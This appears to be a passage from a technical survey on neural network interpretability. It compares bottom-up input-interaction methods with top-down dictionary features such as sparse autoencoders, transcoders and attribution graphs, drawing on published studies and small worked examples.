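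If this account is right, someone should be able to write the weights without copying them. One of the researchers did this with a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, as Olah describes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. On artificial curves, the handwritten neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but unlike the originals, they didn't cope with varied colors and textures. Neel Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, says that putting the handwritten neurons into the network mostly restored its original performance, but gives no figure.

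This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because a badly wrong account would probably have produced a detector that didn't work. It supports the account of how the network handles angle and radius, but it doesn't explain how the network ignores color and texture, which is much of what makes curves hard to find in photographs.

It also took Cammarata and colleagues months to understand the curve neurons, though they had expected to need a week. As with "If … then", they already had the units they wanted to explain when they started.

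Later work questions whether those ten neurons are the right units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found curve detectors that were missing from the known family. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the SAE features are both fragments of one structure. Its method allows a feature to have several dimensions, and one such feature is active for curves at every angle. The position within that feature gives the angle. The account of lines combining into curves could still hold, since the construction is much the same at every angle, but it would then have to explain the whole family instead of ten separate detectors.

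### Measuring which inputs act together

It is also possible to study combinations of inputs without opening the network. One removes some of the inputs, runs the network again and records the output. "Removing" an input normally means replacing it with something neutral, such as a padding token in place of a word. Let $v(S)$ be the output, as a single number, when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The interaction of the inputs in $S$ is

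$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The formula is known as the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to measure what a group of players achieves together beyond what its smaller groups achieve.

Take a model that scores how positive a review is, with some invented scores. With both words masked the score is 0, with "not" alone it is −0.2, with "good" alone it is 0.8, and with "not good" it is −0.7. The interaction of the two words is

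$$I(\{\text{not}, \text{good}\}) = -0.7 - (-0.2) - 0.8 + 0 = -1.3$$

The effects of the separate words add up to a score of 0.6, and the interaction of −1.3 brings it down to the true −0.7. The interactions of all the subsets of $S$ always add up to exactly $v(S)$, even for an untrained network, because this is an algebraic identity. The exact match therefore isn't evidence for anything. We still have to test whether a few of the interactions are enough.

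Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tested this in many networks. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) found only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in trained networks. For comparison, 12 input variables have 4,096 possible subsets. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) likewise reports a few large interactions and many close to zero. An interaction counts as salient if its size exceeds a threshold chosen by the researchers, so the number found depends on that choice.

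The large interactions recur, which is a better sign that they are real. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) describes earlier findings that the same interactions tend to appear for other inputs of the same category, and in other networks trained on the task. We would have little reason to expect this if they were just a by-product of the arithmetic.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts in AI Models* (2023), by the same group, proves that interactions are sparse under three conditions. Very large sets of inputs must have no joint effects of their own, the network must on average become more confident as more of the input is visible, and its confidence must not collapse when part of the input is hidden. These conditions seem reasonable for recognizing an object in a photograph, but they are less obviously true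 of a long logical argument, where one missing word can change the answer. The first condition also assumes part of what we want to find out, which is whether large sets of inputs have joint effects.

The number of interactions needed to describe a network also depends on which kinds of interaction are allowed. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains any of ten particular swear words and 0 otherwise. This rule is simple, but the Harsanyi formula measures "and" relationships, so describing the rule takes 1,023 interactions, one for each non-empty subset of the ten words, each equal to 1 or −1. A single "or" interaction describes the same rule, so later papers from the group, including *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), use both kinds. But there is more than one way to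 divide an output between "and" and "or" interactions, and the researchers choose a division that leaves few large terms.

Interactions also have a narrower meaning than the rules from the weight tables. They describe how the output changes on masked inputs, including partly masked sentences that may never have appeared in training. Two networks that work in completely different ways will have identical interactions if they give the same outputs on those inputs.

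### Searching through long inputs

Computing every interaction among $n$ inputs exactly takes $2^n$ runs of the model, which is about a million for 20 words and infeasible for a page of text.

Assuming that words mostly interact with their neighbors saves a lot of computation. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, did this with a related measure of interaction. Their method repeatedly splits a sentence at the point where the two sides interact least. In the negative review "a waste of good performance", it identified "waste of good" as the most important phrase, which explains why the word "good" didn't make the prediction positive. They also tried starting from single words and merging the ones that interacted most, but this worked less well than splitting. Because of the assumption about neighbors,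 the method could easily miss an interaction between an "If" at the start of a long sentence and a "then" near the end.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) instead assumes only that few interactions matter, wherever the interacting words appear. It rewrites the model's output as a sum of Fourier terms. Each term belongs to a set of inputs, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of them is masked. The masks are chosen so that the terms fall into groups and each measurement gives the total of one group. If a group contains only one large term, the pattern across several measurements shows which inputs it involves, much as an error-correcting code shows which bit is wrong. The method then subtracts that term and continues with the rest.

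SPEX can handle around 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. When parts of long inputs were masked, it predicted language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. But SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs to explain one output.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by about a factor of ten. It relies on the observation that when a large set of inputs interacts, some of its smaller subsets usually do too. It runs the language model on a moderate number of masked inputs, fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees, which take little compute to analyze. The method would work badly for a model in which three words had a strong joint effect but no single word or pair had any. Such cases seem uncommon in the tasks tested so far.

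### Models that are readable from the input up

Instead of explaining a finished network, one can restrict what the network is able to learn. The simplest restriction is to forbid interactions. An additive model computes

$$f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

where $b$ is a constant and each $f_i$ can be any curve, but depends on only one variable. Someone can plot all the curves and see everything the model does. With the invented scores above, an additive model that was right about each word separately would give "not good" 0.6, which is badly wrong. Many versions therefore add a limited number of terms for pairs of variables, which one can still plot as heat maps.

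For some data, the restriction barely worsens predictions. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their additive model with pair terms scored 0.858, where 0.5 is again guessing, and random forests, which are much harder to read, scored 0.846. The additive model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients did better than average because the hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, so a model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Because asthma had a separate term, the researchers could see it and remove it.

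This depends on having variables like age and asthma. A plot of how one pixel affects the prediction would be useless, because the same pixel may be part of a wing in one photograph and part of the sky in another.

Concept bottleneck models add a layer of named concepts between the input and the prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one network to predict 112 concepts, such as wing color, from photographs of birds, and a second, simpler part to predict the species from the concepts alone. An ordinary network identified about 82% of the birds correctly. The bottleneck model identified about 80% when both parts were trained together and 76% when they were trained separately. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A user can correct a concept, for example by telling the model that the wing is black, and see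 whether the prediction changes.

Only the second part is readable, though, because an ordinary neural network still computes concepts like "black wing" from the pixels. The concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem called concept leakage. A concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the second part may use the difference between 0.02 and 0.05 as information about the image that has nothing to do with the concept.

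Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", on images that included no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every image, so the model should have done no better than guessing, but it did clearly better. Training both parts together makes leakage more likely, because the second part's errors then also shape the concepts. Some of the jointly trained bird model's extra accuracy may therefore come from leakage. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 leaves less room for hidden information but often lowers accuracy.

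Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer from input to output. The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of separate variables, starting with the token and its position. Each attention head reads a few chosen variables, attends to one position according to a table of matching values, and writes its result into a new variable without changing the old ones. During training, the choices are probabilities that gradually become definite. Afterwards, one can translate the model directly into a Python program and step through it with a debugger.

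These programs learned to sort short lists, check whether brackets match and find names in text about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, partly because discrete choices are hard to train. A less strict option is to train a transformer with most of its weights set to zero, although *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* questions whether the resulting circuits capture the whole computation.

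### How many combinations matter?

If each of $n$ inputs can be present or absent, there are $2^n$ combinations, and a network could in principle treat each one differently. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) uses this to show how demanding a full explanation would be. It calls a function interpretable to a person if that person, given the same inputs in familiar terms, reaches the same results. To be certain of this, one would have to check every possible input. For an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, that is about $10^{30}$ cases.

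They suggest compressing the inputs into a smaller set of concepts that preserve everything relevant to the task. This helps only if there are few concepts. The 112 concepts in the bird model have even more combinations than the 100 pixels, but nobody has to check them all because the model uses a simple weighted sum to turn concepts into species. The simplicity of the rule therefore matters more here than the number of inputs.

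The usual reply to the exponential problem is that real networks use very few of the possible combinations. For one input at a time, the evidence for this is fairly good: Zhang's group found it in many kinds of networks, and SPEX couldn't work on long texts if it were badly wrong. But the number of terms needed to describe a network depends on the kind of term. For example, a function that computes whether an odd number of its inputs are switched on has a Harsanyi interaction for every non-empty set of inputs, and the interactions get larger as the sets do. The Fourier terms that SPEX uses describe the same function with one term and a constant. A researcher who finds no sparse explanation may therefore have picked the wrong kind of term.

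It is less clear how far the reply extends from single inputs to the whole network. Eighty interactions may explain one sentence, but the next sentence has different words and may need eighty others. Even the one-layer transformer looks simple one sentence at a time, because a 20-token sentence uses at most 210 of the 2.5 billion entries in a head's attention table.

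## Why do the two kinds of explanation fail to meet?

Top-down work produces parts, such as SAE features, and bottom-up work produces rules about inputs. Two networks small enough to check by hand show why a part need not match any rule, even when both describe the same network.

### Two networks that give the same answers

Network A takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden neurons:

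$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The output $y$ is the exclusive-or of the inputs, so it is 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. In the network, $h_1$ is the number of inputs that are on, and $h_2$ is 1 only if both are. Subtracting $2h_2$ from $h_1$ therefore gives 0 when both inputs are on.

Someone working top-down starts with the hidden activations, whose only nonzero values are (1, 0) and (2, 1). At least two dictionaries of unit-length directions reconstruct these exactly. The first follows the neurons, using (1, 0) for "how many are on" and (0, 1) for "both are on". The vector (2, 1) needs strengths of 2 and 1, so the penalty in the SAE's training loss, which adds up the strengths, is 3. The second dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with a direction that points at (2, 1). That vector then needs only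 the new direction, with strength $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and (1, 0) is active only when exactly one input is on. No dictionary of unit-length directions can reconstruct (2, 1) exactly with a lower penalty, because the strengths must add up to at least the vector's length.

Training an SAE on network A would therefore favor "exactly one on" and "both on" over the count and the overlap that the network computes. The sparse code is correct about the activations but explains very little. The strength of "exactly one on" is $h_1 - 2h_2$, which is already the output, so the feature doesn't show the counting that produced it. Neither dictionary shows which single input was on, because both cases produce the activations (1, 0).

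Network B computes the same function differently:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

One neuron detects $x_1$ without $x_2$, the other detects $x_2$ without $x_1$, and the network adds them.

| Inputs | Hidden activations in A | Hidden activations in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
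| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Since the two networks have the same outputs, they also have the same interactions, 1 for each input separately and −2 for the pair. These numbers happen to match network A, which adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are on. Nothing in network B corresponds to the −2, because neither of its neurons is active when both are on. An SAE, by contrast, would find the right parts in B but not in A. We could tell the networks apart by reading their weights, but this is easy only because the hidden neurons connect directly to the inputs.

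### Structure in the data or in the model?

On the top-down side, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, instead of features of the model, which its own computations use. A further worry with language models is that some of this structure may come from the text, which has a lot of structure before any model processes it.

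*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason why an SAE might find meaningful-looking features even in a random network that has learned nothing. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$, even a random one, gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is the same sparse list with a new set of directions.

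Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, particularly at the larger sizes. As a control, they gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, and the labels then did little better than guessing. Good scores seem to require consistent token embeddings, but not a trained network.

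The main reply is that trained and randomized models can have different kinds of features even when their labelling scores are similar. A feature that responds only to the word "nature" is very easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, while features in randomized models generally stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude that the labelling score is inadequate and say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models.

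*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, also supports this. It compares SAEs from a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs from one with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model were only slightly better on labelling but far better at isolating concepts, such as a person's profession, in a few features. Some of that advantage comes from the models themselves, since probes applied directly to the residual stream scored 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

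The best evidence that a model's training matters comes from repeated SAE runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Roughly half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer features were stable and most were unstable.

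This is hard to explain if SAEs only pick up statistics of the text, but it doesn't show that the model uses the stable features. Any SAE that trained well on network A would find "exactly one on", so that feature would be perfectly stable, even though the hidden neurons compute a count and an overlap.

### Good scores for the wrong parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation vector. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs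 recovered were among the most common.

Recovery also depended on the sparsity rule. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, top-k SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the sparsity limit to a whole batch of activations instead of to each one, recovered only three, though they still explained about two thirds of the variance.

Nobody knows the right answer for real models, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE does when it can hardly learn. They gave an SAE for Gemma 2 2B random decoder directions and let each direction move only slightly during training. Its labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. It scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the normal SAE, on a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others.

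These results are less damaging than they first appear, because the limit on movement, a cosine similarity of 0.8 (about 37 degrees), leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Freezing the directions completely lowered the editing score to around 0.6. But even the frozen SAE matched the normal one at detecting a concept with a single feature, at one sparsity setting. Among 73,728 directions, some will fit almost any concept by chance, so finding a dictionary feature that matches a word or topic is weak evidence that the network represents the concept in that way.

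### Examples don't state the condition

Even if a feature is real, the texts that activate it most strongly may fit several descriptions of what triggers it. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a feature for Arabic text that might respond to any Arabic letter or might also depend on grammar. A table of tokens would explain a response to letters alone, but a response that depends on grammar would require an account of how the model combines words.

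The examples can also suggest a narrower meaning than the feature has in a particular computation. In the essay's study of how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, some features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of those features' strongest examples across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. A researcher who relied only on the examples might have missed the features' role in the clauses.

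Absorption can also make the condition for a feature's activation strange. *SAEBench* traces absorption to pairs of concepts in which one implies the other, as India implies Asia. The sparsity penalty is lower if the Asia feature means "Asia except India", because then only the India feature activates on a passage about India. The examples for the Asia feature might show Japan and Thailand, and few readers would notice that India was missing. Someone trying to derive the feature from words would have to include the exception, even though it exists because the dictionary also has an India feature and may have nothing to do with how the model treats Asia.

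Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object more broadly that labelling features from their activations assumes every feature has a meaning and overlooks its role in the computation. They propose classifying features from the weights and checking the result by ablation (removing a feature to see what changes). This should help with features that matter mainly for their effect on later layers, because input examples are least informative about them.

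### Clear at opposite ends of the network

Bottom-up explanations have been most successful close to the input, as in one-layer transformers and the first layer of InceptionV1. Dictionaries seem most valuable in deeper layers, where people hope they will reveal abstractions such as deception or goals, which nobody can find with a list of words. One reason for this gap is that features in deeper layers of a trained model tend to depend less on any particular token, which Heap and colleagues measured as a growing spread over tokens.

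Dictionaries also tend to be more reproducible in later layers. For SAEs with 16,384 entries on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B it fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Some Pythia models didn't follow this pattern.

The labels show the same mismatch. Among well-labelled features, the word "substring" appeared in the labels of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of unstable and 32% of stable ones. Unstable features were typically described in terms of capital letters, punctuation and parts of words. These are the easiest features to restate as rules about tokens, but another SAE trained on the same activations often won't contain them. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when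 four times as many were removed.

The two kinds of explanation overlap somewhat, because many stable features respond to a single word or a few synonyms. A bottom-up explanation of those features would probably apply across dictionaries. But it would leave out many of the other stable features, which respond to phrases, grammatical roles or broad topics.

### Features that aren't single directions

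An unstable feature may be part of a stable structure with more than one dimension. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in largely the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. Similarly, two maps can cover the same town even if one uses north and east as axes and the other uses northeast and southeast.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different starting values found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane that one SAE found reappeared in only about a quarter of the others. They point out that this shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

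InceptionV1's curve detectors may be an example of this in a real network. If they are fragments of a single structure, a correct explanation of how one detector is computed from pixels could still cover only an arbitrary part of that structure.

### The strong feature hypothesis

All these difficulties would be temporary if a network consisted only of features with clear meanings. With a better dictionary, researchers could work out the condition for each feature in it. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines this view and distinguishes the weak claim that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space from the strong claim that all or nearly all of them are. People often confuse the two claims.

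A complete catalogue of features would need three premises. The first is the strong claim, and the second is superposition, which makes room for enough directions. These two don't imply that people could understand the features, so the third is that each direction has one meaning that makes sense by itself. The essay argues against the first and third premises but doesn't dispute superposition. If all three were true, researchers could in principle list every feature and check whether any was dangerous, a strategy that Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* also discusses.

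One objection to single meanings is that there is no natural list of simple concepts. If "dog" is a simple concept, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is another one or a kind of dog. A bigger dictionary doesn't settle this, since a large enough one could have a separate entry for every example in the data. The essay also points out that a computation can have working variables that correspond to nothing outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter means from the program's inputs and outputs alone. If a language model had such a variable, an SAE might find its direction, but the examples that activate it would look random, and there might be no simple rule about words that matches it.

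That objection seems strong, although it shows only that such variables are possible. The essay doesn't identify one in a language model.

The argument against the strong claim is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system can know something without containing a symbol for it. Suppose a chess player chooses moves by consulting a board in their head. They still have to choose a move on that inner board, and if they do this by consulting yet another representation, the explanation never ends. At some point a mechanism must behave correctly without consulting a representation. A network could likewise move knights legally because of many small habits, with no feature for the rule. The essay also gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. It may prefer a move because of the total result of a long search, in which case no single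 part of the system contains the reason.

AlphaZero is a weak comparison for language models, and according to the essay, it would be surprising to find a literal tree search in their weights. Network B, a simpler example, correctly outputs 0 when both inputs are on, but its hidden activations are then the same as when both are off. Its hidden layer therefore has no feature for "both on". The interaction of −2 describes how the network behaves in that case, and no top-down method could find a matching part in the hidden layer, however good its dictionary.

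None of this counts against the weak claim, which the essay accepts. Many directions are evidently more than accidents of training. Steering experiments show that changing some directions reliably changes a model's behavior in the expected way. Gerasimov and colleagues' ablations show that removing stable features damages predictions much more than removing unstable ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of the features in a 512-entry dictionary had a match in a same-sized dictionary trained with a different seed, as did 87% at 4,096 entries. This fell to 55% at 32,768 entries, but about half of even those features also had matches in every larger dictionary tested.

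The strong claim is harder to test. In replies to comments on the essay, its author suggested that if the claim were true, large enough SAEs should converge on one set of features, and said that there was no sign of this. The falling match rate in larger dictionaries also seems to be evidence against the claim. However, Korznikov and colleagues made their artificial activations by summing fixed directions, so the linear part of the strong claim was true of those activations, and three of the four SAE designs still missed more than 90% of the directions. Dictionaries could therefore disagree because the SAEs failed, even if the directions exist. A later comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points to a more direct kind of evidence, a mechanism in a real model that is difficult to describe in terms of such directions.

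This matters most when one wants to show that a model contains nothing worrying, because that requires knowing that the catalogue is complete and that dangerous behavior can't come from a computation with no feature of its own. Finding one direction and confirming that changing it has the expected effect is enough to show that a model does represent something worrying, and the weak claim makes it reasonable to search for such directions.

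## Can internal features be traced back to the input through a graph?

Steering a feature and seeing the expected effect shows that the feature matters, but not what in the prompt activated it. To find out, one can take the features from a dictionary and trace which earlier features activated this one, which features activated those, and so on back to the tokens. The result is a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are their effects on each other. The nodes come from a top-down method, and the edges are meant to supply the bottom-up part of the explanation.

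### From SAE features to transcoders

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) built early graphs of this kind from SAE features. It tested the method on subject-verb agreement and labelled each feature by what activates it or by what it makes the model predict. The graphs can also help when a classifier built on a language model relies on a signal it shouldn't. A person can inspect the features in the classifier's circuit and ablate those unrelated to the task, even when no available data separates the unwanted signal from the wanted one.

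The links between SAE features are hard to generalize from one input to others, though, because they often run through MLP layers. The earlier neuron, for example, outputs 1 only if "not" and "good" are both present, so removing "good" lowers its output by 1 if "not" is there and changes nothing otherwise. The link from "good" to whatever this neuron feeds therefore depends on the rest of the sentence, and a link in a real model can pass through thousands of neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt. The experiment wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

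Their solution is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder. It has the same form as an SAE, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it predicts what the MLP layer would output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_d\, z(x) + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer and $z(x)$ lists the strengths of the transcoder's features. The sparsity penalty is the same as an SAE's.

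Now take feature $i$ in one layer and feature $j$ in a later one. When feature $i$ is active, the transcoder adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its strength $z_i$. Feature $j$ computes its own strength by multiplying the stream by its encoder vector $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The strength $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt, but $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 2 when its strength is 4 and nothing when it is off. The MLP's nonlinearity is now in the step that determines how active each feature is. For a path through an attention head, the contribution also depends on the share of attention the head gives to the earlier token, which varies with the prompt, and on the head's fixed transformation.

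The same calculation can start from tokens. Multiplying each token's embedding by a feature's encoder vector shows how much that token would directly activate the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues concluded, without using any example text, that it responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones. The transcoder's features also seem about as readable as an SAE's. In a blind comparison of 50 features from each, the researchers found a pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

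### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into the method that most later work uses. They studied a small 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time.

They start by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so the prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all features up to that point:

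$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. This makes the graphs shorter, because models often repeat much the same feature in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version had only features that read from the first layer. On average, a path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But the chain may be real. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the model does this too, the shorter graph hides it.

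A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP layer. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This slightly understates the agreement, because the test left out prompts on which the original was very confident, but the agreement is still too low to use the replacement in place of the original.

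For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections. They add the transcoder's reconstruction error back in at every layer and position, as an extra node. They also run the original model once, record its attention patterns and normalization scaling factors, and hold these fixed. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

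With attention fixed, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, including those through attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation threshold. Edges can start at token embeddings, active features or error nodes, and they end at features or at the scores for possible next tokens.

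*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same construction to explain the score of a linear probe. The graph ends at that score instead of at the next token, so it connects the probe's concept to the prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, the method takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and scales them to add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, then

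$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots$$

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. Dropping the nodes with little influence on the output typically removes about nine tenths of them and a fifth of the explained behavior. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes.

Researchers then group the remaining nodes by hand. In the acronym example, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered was that the word starts with D. Automatic clustering wasn't good enough for this in 2025. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports useful groupings from GPT-5 mini, but only for one model and a limited set of tasks. GPT-5 mini wasn't given each feature's layer or how the features influenced each other.

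The analysis so far describes only the replacement model. The last step tests the graph on the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of both.

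In their graph, the token "Dallas" activates features about Dallas, which activate features about Texas. The word "capital" activates features about capitals, which activate a "say a capital" group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of the token "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

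When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. They also built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with the California features from that graph, the model answered "Sacramento".

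The swap is the best of these tests because it predicts a specific wrong answer. The changes in other features are weaker evidence than they look, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces features before that layer to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and rely mainly on the effects on the output.

They also estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, not a benchmark result, and the published cases come from the successes.

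Arithmetic is a stricter test of the labels, because one can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. On the way they needed features for combinations such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". A bit of algebra explains why. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form $u(a) + v(b)$, and

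$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]$$

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is above twice the threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above the threshold, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't be built from the two numbers in one step.

Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled some features from their example texts, for instance mistaking a "6 and 9" feature for one that means "the sum ends in 5". Such mistakes are presumably more common in vaguer subjects than in arithmetic, because nobody can list all the cases. Suppressing features also gave untidy results. Without the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Without the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

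### Where the trail goes cold

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. On one example prompt, features and tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to tokens rather than to error nodes. Tracing can be much less successful on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues studied the model's refusal of a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't find out what had led to the refusal.

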